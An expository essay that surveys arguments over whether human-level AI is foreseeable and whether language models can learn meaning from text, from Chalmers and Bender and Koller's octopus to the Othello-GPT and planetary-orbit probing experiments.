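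Human performance on the same task gives another reason not to treat low prediction error as a measure of understanding. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues (2022) found that people were worse than even a small version of GPT-3 at guessing the next token in ordinary web text. If prediction error measured understanding, that small model would understand text better than people do, which is hard to believe after using it. Predicting well may still require knowledge that amounts to understanding, but showing that takes evidence about what the model has learned, not just its average error.

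Both laws describe how developers built models in the early 2020s, and practice has since changed. The 20-token rule gives the lowest loss for a training budget but ignores the cost of serving millions of users, which is lower for a small model. Meta reportedly trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times what the rule recommends, as *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) notes. Since 2024, developers have also made large gains with two methods that neither law covers: reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, and letting a model write out long intermediate reasoning before it answers.

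### Possible, foreseeable, inevitable

These arguments make it easy to confuse three claims. Human-level AI may be *possible*, meaning that no law of nature forbids it. It may be *foreseeable*, meaning that the evidence supports a substantial probability of it within a stated time. Or it may be *inevitable*, meaning that it will come whatever people decide. Kurzweil often wrote as if it were inevitable. Cotra's figures support at most the claim that it is foreseeable, since they leave a 22 per cent chance of no transformative AI before 2100.

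David Chalmers, who had used the cake recipe to parody Searle's argument, distinguished the claims more carefully in *The Singularity* (2010). He concluded that there will be human-level AI "before long, absent defeaters", where "before long" meant within centuries. A defeater is anything that stops people from using their capacity to build human-level AI, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention. He defended the conclusion in two ways.

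Chalmers's emulation argument is that the brain is a machine, that we will be able to emulate it before long, and that emulating it will produce AI. Searle could accept the first step, and his doubts about understanding don't affect the last, because Chalmers needs only a system that behaves as intelligently as a person. The second step is doubtful. In 1986 researchers published a nearly complete wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, but by 2024 no simulation had reproduced the full range of its behaviour. In 2024 a large consortium completed a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, but a person has roughly 700,000 times as many, and a wiring map doesn't show how strongly each connection acts or how it changes with learning. Carlsmith reports that neuroscientists could not yet reliably measure how even one neuron turns its inputs into outputs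 in a behaving animal. This evidence doesn't show that emulation will take more than a few centuries, but there is little basis for predicting that it will happen sooner.

His evolutionary argument has fewer steps. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if a blind process could do that, so can we before long. We seem to have an advantage because we can aim at a goal and evolution can't. But Cotra's estimate for evolution, 10⁴¹ operations, is more than 10¹⁷ times the training computation of GPT-3, so we would need a much more efficient method. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised a subtler problem in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Only a planet where intelligence evolved has anyone on it to make the argument. Even if evolution produces intelligence on just one planet in a trillion, the people there will see that it succeeded, so we can infer little from its success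 here about how hard the task was.

Together the arguments make a strong case that human-level AI is possible, but a weaker case for any timescale. Chalmers put the probability of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. He also does not claim that it is inevitable. His conclusion holds only "absent defeaters", and governments and companies can choose not to build it.

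### The complexity brake and the first step

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves attacked premise 3 in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They argued that human-level software would require a scientific understanding of human cognition, and that such understanding does not grow exponentially. The more researchers learn about a natural system, the more special cases and new theories they need to describe it. Allen and Greaves called this the complexity brake. They expected people at the end of the century to still be wondering whether the Singularity was near.

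Kurzweil replied that the brain's design has to fit in the genome. The genome holds about 800 million bytes, which compress to about 50 million when repetitions are removed, and he attributed about half of that to the brain. Moravec had similarly noted in 1998 that a few billion bits of genome cannot specify the connections of 100 billion neurons one by one. This is a good reply to the view that evolution designed every connection separately, but a weaker reply to the brake. Short instructions can produce something very hard to understand, and the genome works only inside a living cell, in a body that learns from its surroundings for decades.

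Language models avoided the brake because their developers built them without first working out how people understand sentences. The developers still can't explain in detail how their own models work. Allen and Greaves may have been right about neuroscience, but they were wrong to think that progress in AI had to wait for it. Training is limited, however, by the computation it requires. On Hoffmann and colleagues' original formula, halving the two parts of the loss that scaling can reduce takes about eight times the parameters and twelve times the text, and so more than 90 times the computation. Steady improvement by this means depended on exponentially growing spending, so a recession or a shortage of electricity could slow it even if the theory was right.

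In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), Dreyfus criticized the idea of the Singularity by repeating his old comparison to climbing a tree to reach the moon. He now called the mistake the first-step fallacy, a name he credited to Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to treat an early success as the first step on a path that leads to the goal.

Forecasters in the 1960s deserved Dreyfus's criticism. Their successors have more than a first step, because the curve has held over seven orders of magnitude, which is a reason to expect it to hold for one more. But the curve describes loss and doesn't show what loss would correspond to human-level intelligence, so Dreyfus's warning still applies to the jump from lower loss to general competence. To show that progress will stop short of human level, however, a critic has to go beyond that warning and identify an obstacle, which two later arguments try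 to do.

### Conversation as a complex system

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that human intelligence is a capacity of a complex system, the brain and nervous system, and that nobody can model such systems mathematically in the way a computer would need. The parts of a complex system change one another, its behaviour depends on context, and small differences can grow into large ones. Many such systems are also *non-ergodic*, which means roughly that even a very long record of the past is not a fair sample of what may come. In conversation, one of their main examples, any remark can change the subject, the mood or what a word means between the speakers, so they conclude that no training set could prepare a machine to converse as people do.

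The properties they list are real but do not prove their conclusion. A weather model cannot predict whether it will rain in Geneva on a particular day next March, yet it can generate weather that looks like March in Geneva. Similarly, a machine need not predict what this nurse will say next about the girl in bed 4, only say something a competent nurse might. The book appeared a few months before ChatGPT, and language models have since held long, varied conversations that their training text did not contain. Landgrebe and Smith's point about sampling is more useful for describing a limit of these models. A model trained on text from before 2020 had no examples of conversations about Covid-19. People had none either, but they could learn about the disease as it spread, while the model could not unless somebody gave it the new information or retrained it.

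### A proof that learning is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest, Federico Adolfi and colleagues attempted a stronger argument, a mathematical proof. They wrote the paper partly to answer claims that AGI is inevitable. They accept that cognition may be computation and that a program with human-like abilities may exist, but they claim that finding one by learning from data would take an impossibly long time.

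In their set-up, a situation is a string of *n* symbols, and each situation has a set of behaviours that a person might appropriately show. An engineer can draw as many examples of situations and behaviours as she likes from a probability distribution *D* and use any learning method. She has to produce a program, within a given length limit, that responds appropriately more often than chance. The margin over chance can be small, provided it does not shrink too fast as *n* grows. The data are perfect and the pass mark is low, so a proof that even this version of the task is too hard would be impressive.

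The proof shows that a fast method for the engineer's task would also solve a problem thought to have no fast solution. Suppose you know that one of two things is true of a distribution: either a short program gets every case right, or no short program does noticeably better than chance. Earlier work by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara implies that no fast method can always tell which, given a widely believed assumption about hard problems. But if the engineer had a fast method, you could give it examples from the distribution and test the program it produced on fresh ones. If the program beat chance, a perfect program must exist, and if it didn't, none does. So, under the same assumption, her method can't exist. "Fast" here means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. For *n* = 100, *n*³ is a million steps, but 2ⁿ is more than 10³⁰.

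Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, identified the gap in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024). The proof depends on allowing *D* to be any distribution, including those constructed to be hard. Human behaviour, however complicated, covers a much narrower range, and a problem that is intractable in general can be easy in the cases that matter. If the appropriate response to every situation were "yes", for example, the engineer could solve the problem at once. The set-up also contains nothing specific to people. The same theorem would apply if "situation" meant a photograph and "behaviour" meant naming the animal in it, but neural networks learned to do that years ago.

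This objection seems to me decisive against the proof as it stands, but it does not show that human-like behaviour is tractable to learn. Today's language models don't settle the question either. They respond appropriately far more often than chance, but the theorem is about how the computation required grows as situations get longer, and a single model of fixed size can't refute a claim about growth.

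Guerzhoy describes two barriers to repairing the proof. First, it would need a precise mathematical definition of "human-like" to show that human-like distributions are among the hard ones. Second, every real learning system has *inductive biases*, built-in tendencies to find some patterns more readily than others. If those biases suit human behaviour, the system may learn it quickly while failing on most other distributions. A repaired proof would have to show that no workable system has suitable biases, although children evidently learn the behaviour from a finite number of examples.

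## 2013–2022: whether meaning can be learned from text alone

In 1986 the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota wondered whether artificial intelligence would ever "crash the barrier of meaning". Mitchell (2019) revived the phrase in *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning*, which first appeared in the New York Times in November 2018. Mitchell (2020) explains in *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI* that the barrier separates people, who actually understand the situations they meet, from machines, which do not yet have a humanlike understanding of the concepts we try to teach them.

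Mitchell's evidence in 2018 was a list of mistakes made by AI systems. Her phone transcribed the start of "The bareheaded man needed a hat" as "The bear headed man". Google Translate rendered a pig's pen as "le stylo", a writing pen, the same kind of error Bar-Hillel had described with his toy-box example almost sixty years earlier. Programs that played a video game better than any person failed when somebody changed the background colour. Mitchell doubted that bigger networks and more data would be enough to overcome the barrier of meaning, and she was certain that forecasts of human-level AI for the mid-2020s would not come true.

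Current language models correctly interpret "pen" in the pig example, largely because they use bigger networks and more training data. Mitchell may still be right that they lack understanding, but errors of this kind are no longer good evidence for that. Other critics argued, without relying on any particular error, that no amount of text contains what a machine would need to learn meaning.

### Words and their neighbours

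The opposite view goes back to the linguists Zellig Harris, in 1954, and J. R. Firth, who wrote in 1957 that you know a word "by the company it keeps". According to their *distributional hypothesis*, words that occur in similar contexts have similar meanings. Suppose we count how often three words occur near three others in a small collection of text (the counts are invented):

| | near "doctor" | near "high" | near "new" |
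|---|---|---|---|
| fever | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| temperature | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| shoe | 0 | 3 | 4 |

Each row is a vector. The usual measure of similarity, the cosine, multiplies two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. Each vector here has length 5, since 4² + 3² = 5². For "fever" and "temperature" the cosine is (4×3 + 3×4 + 0×0) / (5×5) = 0.96. For "fever" and "shoe" it is 9/25, or 0.36. The program can therefore calculate that "fever" is more closely related to "temperature" than to "shoe" without any experience of the things these words refer to.

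In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google released word2vec, which learned word vectors by predicting neighbouring words instead of counting them. It became famous for analogies such as subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman". The nearest word to the result is "queen", at least if the three original words are excluded. Researchers later extended the method from single words to whole passages with language models.

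Cosines are a crude guide to meaning, because opposites such as "hot" and "cold" also appear in much the same contexts. A more basic worry is that every number in the table relates words only to other words.

### The octopus on the cable

The linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, turned that worry into an argument. They define meaning as a relation, a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) in which *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent that someone can use *e* to evoke. Understanding an expression means recovering *i* from *e*. If the nurse tells a doctor "Bed 4 is burning up", the expression is the sentence itself, and the intent is that the doctor should come and look at the girl. Between the two is the *standing meaning*, which is what the sentence contributes every time it is used, and which also connects language to something outside it. A language model's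 training data contains only the expressions, so Bender and Koller conclude that the model has no way to learn the intents.

They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is brilliant at statistics and eventually learns to predict B's replies very accurately. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

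While A makes small talk, O does well because its replies only have to be coherent. Next, A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks of it. O doesn't know what a coconut is, but B used to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so O says the same. A is satisfied because she supplies the meaning herself, as ELIZA's users did. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. O can't help, and A would discover the fraud if she survived.

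The story contains two claims. The first, that O could not pick out a coconut from several objects, is hard to dispute. The second, that O could not give A useful advice, is a version of the premise that competence requires grounding. It is much less obvious, especially if O could listen to millions of cables, some of them carrying conversations about bears. Bender and Koller argue that the quantity makes no difference, because people keep having new things to say and O would need to memorise infinitely many replies.

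In Bender and Koller's second example, someone trains a language model on all the correct Java code on GitHub, with no compiler and no examples of what any program does when it runs, then asks the model to run a program and report the output. Bender and Koller admit that this test is absurdly unfair because the training data leaves out what the code is for, and they think language models can't learn English for the same reason.

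They add that children do not learn a language from overheard speech alone. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not pick up German. This is good evidence about children, but weak evidence of what a language model could learn, because a model is a very different learner and reads vastly more text than children need.

### The bear prompt and "Three plus five"

Bender and Koller also tested a real language model, GPT-2, in O's place. Given A's plea about the bear and the sticks, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" They then rewrote the plea as a story in which a survival expert is about to answer, and printed the first five continuations. In one, the advice was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. In another, it was to strap the sticks to one's chest. GPT-2 completed "Three plus five equals" with seven, six, ten and five, and once with no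 number. They concluded that GPT-2 did not know what the prompts meant, and that the sum was beyond "any pure LM".

That last prediction failed within months. GPT-3, released in 2020, had learned only to predict text. After a few worked examples in the prompt, it solved all the two-digit additions that its developer, OpenAI, tested and about 80 per cent of the three-digit ones. OpenAI found fewer than 1 per cent of the three-digit problems in the training text, so GPT-3 had not simply memorised them. Current chatbots answer "eight" without any examples. They also tell A not to run, to back away slowly and to make herself look big with the sticks, and they may ask what kind of bear it is.

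Bender and Koller's argument covers only systems that learn from predicting text, so chatbots, which also learn from human ratings and often from images, are not quite fair counterexamples. GPT-3 learned only from predicting text, and its sums refute the idea that a system without access to meaning must memorise its answers one by one.

The claim about coconuts still holds, since nothing in GPT-3's arithmetic shows that its word "coconut" refers to coconuts. But the argument has lost much of its practical interest. Bender and Koller had said that a system trained on form alone would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test", because it cannot connect what it says to the world. If the system keeps passing tests, they can always answer that those tests did not require meaning. They were ready to say this about translation. They wrote that if programs trained on separate texts in two languages came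 to translate as well as programs trained on matched translations, it would follow that accurate translation does not require understanding. This answer is consistent, but giving it each time means conceding that machines can do one more task without grounding.

In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues coined the sceptics' slogan when they described a language model as a *stochastic parrot*, which strings words together according to how they tend to combine and without reference to meaning. Their paper was mostly about the social and environmental harms of large models. Potts, Icard and colleagues, in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), agreed that the best models were still sometimes incoherent in ways that made the label seem apt. But they thought it premature to rule out understanding in future models, since they knew of no definitive argument against it.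 Models are trained to produce likely text, as the slogan suggests, but a network might need to do quite sophisticated things to produce it. In a 2022 survey of 480 researchers by Julian Michael and colleagues, 51 per cent said that a model trained only on text could someday understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### What true statements can teach

However, programmers also write *unit tests*, short pieces of code that check other code. A test might set x to 3 and then assert that x equals 3. Since programmers tend to keep tests that pass, a collection of them is a record of true statements about what code does. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner could get some of the meaning of Java this way, but said that a human developer would have to equip it to recognise the tests, and that it would then have partial grounding.

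Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, worked out how far such statements could take an ideal learner. The learner may ask only whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. It always gets a true answer, and it may ask any finite number of questions. It must then give each expression a representation, such as a number, so that another program, which sees only the representations and the context, can always tell whether two expressions have the same value. This standard measures whether a system can imitate the structure of meaning. Merrill and colleagues grant that if meaning is a matter of identifying objects in the world, an ungrounded system can't have it.

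The learner succeeds for any language that is *strongly transparent*, meaning that an expression has the same value wherever it occurs. For example, "2+6" always equals 8. To represent "2+6", the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and checks whether each one equals "2+6". The first match is "8", so the learner represents "2+6" by the position of "8" in the list. It also gives "4+4" that number, but gives "2+7" a different one.

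Learning meaning from text alone can fail if the values of expressions depend on context. Merrill and colleagues imagine a family of programming languages that differ only in a hidden number, M. In each program, a function returns "true" if a visible number *n* is smaller than M. M may also be infinite, in which case the function always returns "true". Suppose the learner has tried every *n* up to a million and the answer was "true" each time. Then M could be infinite, or it could be 1,000,001. However many numbers the learner tries, M could still be either infinite or a larger finite number, and the two cases require different representations.

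The proof is correct but rather narrow. Merrill and colleagues note that if the learner knows the numbers in its programs never exceed a million, it can halve the range with each question and needs only about 20 questions. Running the programs would not help the learner much, because each run would show whether one *n* is below M, which it already learns from its questions. So the theorem seems to concern the limits of finite evidence more than the limits of text. Merrill and colleagues read it as strengthening Bender and Koller's case and expect natural language to be harder still, but they say explicitly that they have proved nothing about natural language.

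*Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (Wu, Merrill and colleagues, 2022) tested the distinction on real networks. Models trained on an artificial, strongly transparent language learned which expressions were equivalent. When the researchers made the values of expressions depend on context and changed nothing else, the models did worse. The models of the time also had trouble with a similar feature of English. Lois Lane may believe that Superman can fly and not believe that Clark Kent can, although both names refer to the same man.

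### Entailment from the habits of speakers

In the same year, William Merrill published a more hopeful result with two other colleagues in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022). They proved that, given certain assumptions about the people who write the texts, anyone who knew exactly how probable every text was could work out which sentences entail which others. One sentence *entails* another if the second is true in every situation in which the first is true.

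In the simplest version, speakers pick at random from the sentences they believe. Say John is equally likely to have 0, 1, 2 or 3 cats, and there are only three sentences: "John has no cats", "John has a cat" and "John has at least two cats". With one cat, a speaker can say only the second. With two or three, she says the second or the third with equal probability. Now consider texts of two sentences:

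- "At least two" followed by "at least two" has probability 1/8, and so does "at least two" followed by "a cat". The match shows that having at least two cats entails having a cat.
- "A cat" followed by "a cat" has probability 3/8, but "a cat" followed by "at least two" has only 1/8. So the entailment does not run the other way.

A learner could read all this off the frequencies without ever seeing a cat or being told what "two" means.

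Real speakers don't choose at random. The full theorem assumes people who try to be informative and brief, as the philosopher Paul Grice described, and who never tell a listener what she already knows. For such speakers, *x* entails *y* exactly when

*p*(*x*, *y*) / *p*(*x*, end) = *p*(*y*, *y*) / *p*(*y*, end)

where "end" means that the speaker stops. Roughly, *y* is as pointless after *x* as it would be after *y* itself. Counting sentences is a hopeless way to get these probabilities. Merrill and colleagues estimated that sentences of four words would take about 10¹⁰ training sentences, roughly what GPT-3 had, and sentences of ten words about 10¹⁷, or ten million times as much. A language model can estimate the probability of a sentence it has never seen, but they doubted that existing models would do so accurately enough.

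Two years later Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on models such as GPT-2 and Llama 2, using pairs of sentences that people had labelled. The test detected entailment well above chance, and better models generally did better on the broad datasets. But the models treated sentences that already followed from the text as more likely than others, when the theory predicts they should be less likely because people avoid saying them. People do sum up, explain and repeat themselves, and in news, reviews and other text, Merrill and colleagues found that between 0.2 and 1.9 per cent of sentences followed from the five before them. Perfectly Gricean speakers would produce fewer than one in 10,000.

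The reversal is a problem for the theory, and a test is easier to pass when either direction counts as success. The reversed direction held on all the broad datasets, though the original direction worked better on sentences with "and" and "or". The results suggest that the models' probabilities carry real information about which sentences follow from which, for reasons nobody had predicted correctly. But entailment, like similarity, is still a relation between pieces of language.

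### Putnam's permutations

Suppose a machine got all such relations right and knew every true sentence. Would that settle what its words refer to? The American philosopher Hilary Putnam gave an argument in 1981 that it would not. Take a very small world that contains a girl, a nurse and a cat, and move every word one place along, from the girl to the nurse, from the nurse to the cat and from the cat to the girl:

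| Word | Usual interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Ann" | the girl | the nurse |
| "Bo" | the nurse | the cat |
| "Cleo" | the cat | the girl |
| "is feverish" | the girl | the nurse |
| "is human" | the girl, the nurse | the nurse, the cat |
| "examines" | the nurse → the girl | the cat → the nurse |

"Ann is feverish" is true on the usual interpretation. On the other, "Ann" refers to the nurse, and the sentence is still true because "is feverish" now applies to her. "Bo examines Ann" is now about the cat and the nurse, and it is also true. "Cleo is human" is false on both interpretations. Because we reassigned the names and predicates together, no sentence in this language changes its truth value, however long it is. Someone who had only the list of true sentences could not tell whether "Ann" referred to the girl or the nurse.

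The trick works for any number of objects. PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument* gives an example in which "cat" could apply to cherries, as long as the meanings of the other words change to match. Adding a sentence such as "'cat' refers to cats" does not help, because "refers" can be reinterpreted too. The philosopher Jody Azzouni remarks that fixing which sentences are true does little by itself to fix reference.

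Putnam thought it absurd that our words might refer to cherries, and he blamed a philosophical picture, metaphysical realism, for leading to that conclusion. His argument applies to everything a person believes as much as to machines, so if "cat" means cats when we say it, something other than the pattern of our sentences must make it so. Many philosophers look for it in the causes and history of our words. That leaves open whether a language model has it too, since its training text also has causes and a history. But the argument does rule out the idea that a model's words refer to things merely because they are related to one another in the right way.

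### Meaning as a role among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that Bender and Koller, among others, have assumed without showing that reference is the key to meaning. Plenty of meaningful expressions have no referent, such as "perpetual motion machine" or "aphid-sized accordion". Even when an expression has referents, they may not matter most to its meaning. We can imagine postage stamps that are made of glass, too small to see, or bigger than a house. Nobody has considered all these objects in advance, yet we recognise each as a stamp because you pay for it and put it on a letter to have the letter delivered.

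According to *conceptual-role theory*, the concept of a stamp consists in this connection with paying, letters and delivery. The psychologist Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill of DeepMind give another example, the equation *F* = *m* × *a*, which describes how force, mass and acceleration depend on one another. Most of us can say little about what force ultimately is, but our thoughts about it still have meaning. A machine can learn such roles from text because people with those concepts wrote it, much as one can work out a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon. On this view, the octopus knows part of what "coconut" means but not, for example, what coconuts look like. Similarly, people can know part of what "water" means without knowing that water is H₂O.

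Part of this reply does not count against Bender and Koller, who define meaning by communicative intents. Those intents may concern a bank account or a purely imaginary world, so their definition already allows for accordions for aphids. The reply is stronger against their claim that a system can't learn even standing meanings from text alone. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* distinguishes what a sentence means in the language from what a speaker intends by it. A model might know a great deal about what sentences mean without intending anything by them.

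The theory has trouble with words that do have referents. *F* = *m* × *a* has the same form as *V* = *I* × *R*, which relates voltage, current and resistance, so the equation alone can't make *F* stand for force. Other sentences about force will exclude voltage, but Putnam's argument applies to all the sentences together. Piantadosi and Hill write that having the right relationships "allows you to determine the reference". That is true of someone who can already perceive or think about the possible referents and wants to match words to them. They cite experiments in which language models needed only a few examples to align their colour words with actual colours. This suggests that the models were missing little, but the experimenters still had to supply the examples linking words to colours.

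Reference also matters in ordinary use. If two hospitals each have a feverish girl in bed 4, the sentence "The girl in bed 4 has a temperature of 38.5" plays the same role in both, but whether it is true depends on which girl it is about.

Piantadosi and Hill call reference one optional aspect of a concept's role, relevant to some words and not to others. But role theories usually give reference a firmer place. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* points out that even philosophers who explain meaning by inference include the step from seeing a cat to saying "This is a cat", and the step from words to action. A model trained only on text has neither step, so by those theories it has at most the part of the role in between, the inferences from words to other words.

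The view also makes meaning a matter of degree. Cyc's hand-written entry for "fever" has a role among its other entries, so it should have some meaning too, and Piantadosi and Hill do not say how much of a role would amount to understanding. They do claim more for language models than for parrots, arguing that the models have rich internal states that cause what they write, and probably plan their sentences in some implicit way. They admit that the models lack much of what people know about goals and desires, and cannot simulate how their own actions would change their surroundings.

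These are claims about what goes on inside the networks, and Piantadosi and Hill insist that neither the training data nor the architecture can settle them. Bender and Koller had argued from the training data alone. But in 2022 most of the opposing evidence was also indirect, consisting largely of similarities between vectors and success at tasks that seemed to require the right concepts.

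## 2022–2026: what experiments find inside language models

Researchers have to examine a network's internal states to test a claim about what they represent. The usual method has three steps. Suppose a small language model has processed thousands of nursing notes, and we want to know whether its vectors record that a patient has a fever.

We begin by training a *probe*. We collect the vector that the network computes at the end of each note and label it "fever" or "no fever". A *linear* probe multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds the results. With weights of 1 and −1, the vector (3, 1) scores 2 and the vector (1, 3) scores −2, so the probe could classify a note as "fever" whenever its score is above zero. We adjust the weights to fit our labels on some of the notes, then test the probe on the rest.

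A probe can be accurate even if the network has not computed the answer. Every vector carries traces of the words in the note, and a flexible enough probe could compute the answer from those traces by itself. We therefore need a control, such as the same kind of probe on a network whose parameters are still random. If the probe does much better on the trained network, training has made the information easier to read.

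The network may still not use the information that the probe reads, so we also *intervene*. We change (3, 1) to (1, 3) while the network is running and look at what it writes next. If it writes "no action needed" where it would have written "gave paracetamol", that information affects what the network does.

### Othello from a list of moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, took all three steps with a network they named Othello-GPT. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so a single move can change squares far from the new disc.

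Othello-GPT is tiny and old by the standards of 2026, with eight layers and roughly 25 million parameters, about one seven-thousandth as many as GPT-3. Its training text was 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares such as F4 or C5. Like Bender and Koller's octopus, the network received only the messages, with no indication that the tokens named squares, that some squares were neighbours, or that the discs had colours.

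In games outside its training set, the trained network's first choice of move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To check that the network was not repeating memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opened on C5, one of the four possible first moves. This copy's error rate on games outside its training set was still 0.02 per cent.

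The probes classified each square as black, white or empty. Always choosing "empty" would be wrong about 47 per cent of the time. Linear probes did poorly, with error rates of at least 20 per cent on the trained network and about 27 per cent on one with random weights. A more flexible probe, a small two-layer network, had an error rate of only 1.7 per cent on the trained network, but 26.2 per cent on the random one.

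Suppose A4 holds a black disc, B4 holds a white one and C4 is empty. Black can play C4 because this traps the disc on B4. The researchers altered the network's vectors until the probe classified B4 as black. Black then has nothing to trap in that row, so the network should no longer rate C4 as a likely move unless playing there traps a disc in another direction.

They did this in 1,000 positions and counted the errors in each list, both illegal moves included and legal moves left out. When checked against the altered board, the network's lists averaged 0.12 errors with the intervention and 2.68 without it. The intervention worked even for boards that no legal game can reach, where the network cannot have memorised the right moves. For those boards, the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06.

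The linear probes failed because of how the squares were labelled. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) noted that Othello-GPT has to produce moves for both players in turn. Each move depends on which discs belong to the player about to move, and that player alternates between black and white. When Nanda and colleagues relabelled the squares "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe was right up to 99.6 per cent of the time, and they could flip a disc in the model's internal representation of the board by adding a vector. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent, since the researchers may have looked for the wrong thing.

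The network's internal representation of the board does not explain everything it does. From about the thirtieth move, the network often identified all the legal moves in an earlier layer than it identified the whole board. Late in the game an empty square is more likely to be legal, so a shortcut may be enough. Changing the represented board still changed the moves, which suggests that the network combines at least two methods.

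Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven language models, from GPT-2 to models with 7 billion parameters. When trained on all the random games, every model chose an illegal move less than 0.1 per cent of the time. The error rate was about 3 to 6 per cent when the models had to produce two moves in a row. Models already trained on ordinary text usually learned the game more slowly. In the examples the paper shows, the vector for the predicted move was closest to the vector for a neighbouring square on the board.

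They present these results as a counterexample to the view that a model trained on one kind of data cannot solve the symbol grounding problem, and they report up to 99 per cent accuracy in "unsupervised grounding". These claims go well beyond their evidence. Their alignment test measured how closely one model's vectors matched another model's, not how well either matched a board, and the similarities in their table run from 69 to 97 per cent. The models they compared had trained on only 20,000 games, and those trained on random games still chose illegal moves about 27 to 38 per cent of the time, so two models can evidently have similar vectors before either has learned the rules. The low error rates after full training are better support for Li and colleagues' result, because they show that it does not depend on one small network.

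### Orbits without gravity

An intervention can show that a network uses a representation in the task it was trained on, but the network might not use it for anything else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested this by giving trained networks a few examples of a new task and examining how they extrapolated to other inputs.

In the main experiment, a Transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. On new systems its R², a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect, was above 0.9999. The simulated planets obeyed Newton's law of gravity, *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and *r* is the distance between them. A network that had learned this law should need few examples to predict the force on a planet. Vafa and colleagues trained the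 Transformer further on the true force at 1 per cent of the points on the orbits in our solar system, but it predicted the force at the other points poorly.

They then trained it on a larger set of systems and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law its answers followed. In one sample, the program found a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not depend on distance. It found a different formula in each of four other samples. A simple method given the true masses and positions predicted well, and the search recovered Newton's law from its predictions.

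The network still failed when Vafa and colleagues added two true force values from each test system to the training data, which left it to work out how the force changes with distance. They added these values to make the comparison fairer, because a planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit and the network had otherwise received only positions.

They also returned to Othello, labelling boards 0 or 1 at random and training networks to predict the labels from small sets of examples. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, and a network that relies on the board should give them all the same label. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a Transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 at this, no better than an untrained one at 0.71. The trained Transformer scored 0.62 at telling different boards apart, while the untrained one scored 0.84. The trained networks tended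 to treat boards that allow the same next moves as the same, which makes sense, since their Othello training consisted only of predicting moves.

This is compatible with the earlier Othello results. A network can encode the board in its vectors and use it to choose moves, even if the board has little influence on what the network learns when the task changes.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the orbit network's failure partly on the form of its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token, so nothing in the data indicated that interval 3,500 lies next to interval 3,501. After training, a linear probe could recover positions from the token vectors with an R² of only 0.86. Without accurate positions, a network can't calculate the distance to the sun. Liu and colleagues therefore gave their own networks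 plain coordinates and added random noise during training so the networks learned to tolerate small errors.

These networks learned different things depending on how many past positions they received. In Newton's physics, two recent positions are enough to predict the next one if you know the force. An object that moves from 10 to 12 in one unit of time will reach 14 in the next if no force acts on it, and about 13 if a force slows it by 1. A network that receives only the last two positions therefore has to compute the effect of the force. A linear probe read the force from such a network's vectors with an R² of about 0.999.

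A network that received the last 100 positions could instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve, much as the astronomer Johannes Kepler described orbits before Newton explained them. Probes read the dimensions of the ellipse from this network's vectors with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with an R² of only about 0.9. The network predicted orbits more accurately than the one with the short memory.

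The orbits in these simulations are ellipses, so the second network had learned something correct about them, though not the law that researchers wanted. Liu and colleagues also worked on an easier problem than Vafa and colleagues had, because the sun's pull at any given distance was the same in every system, and so the force depended on position alone. They did not test whether their networks could use the force in a new task.

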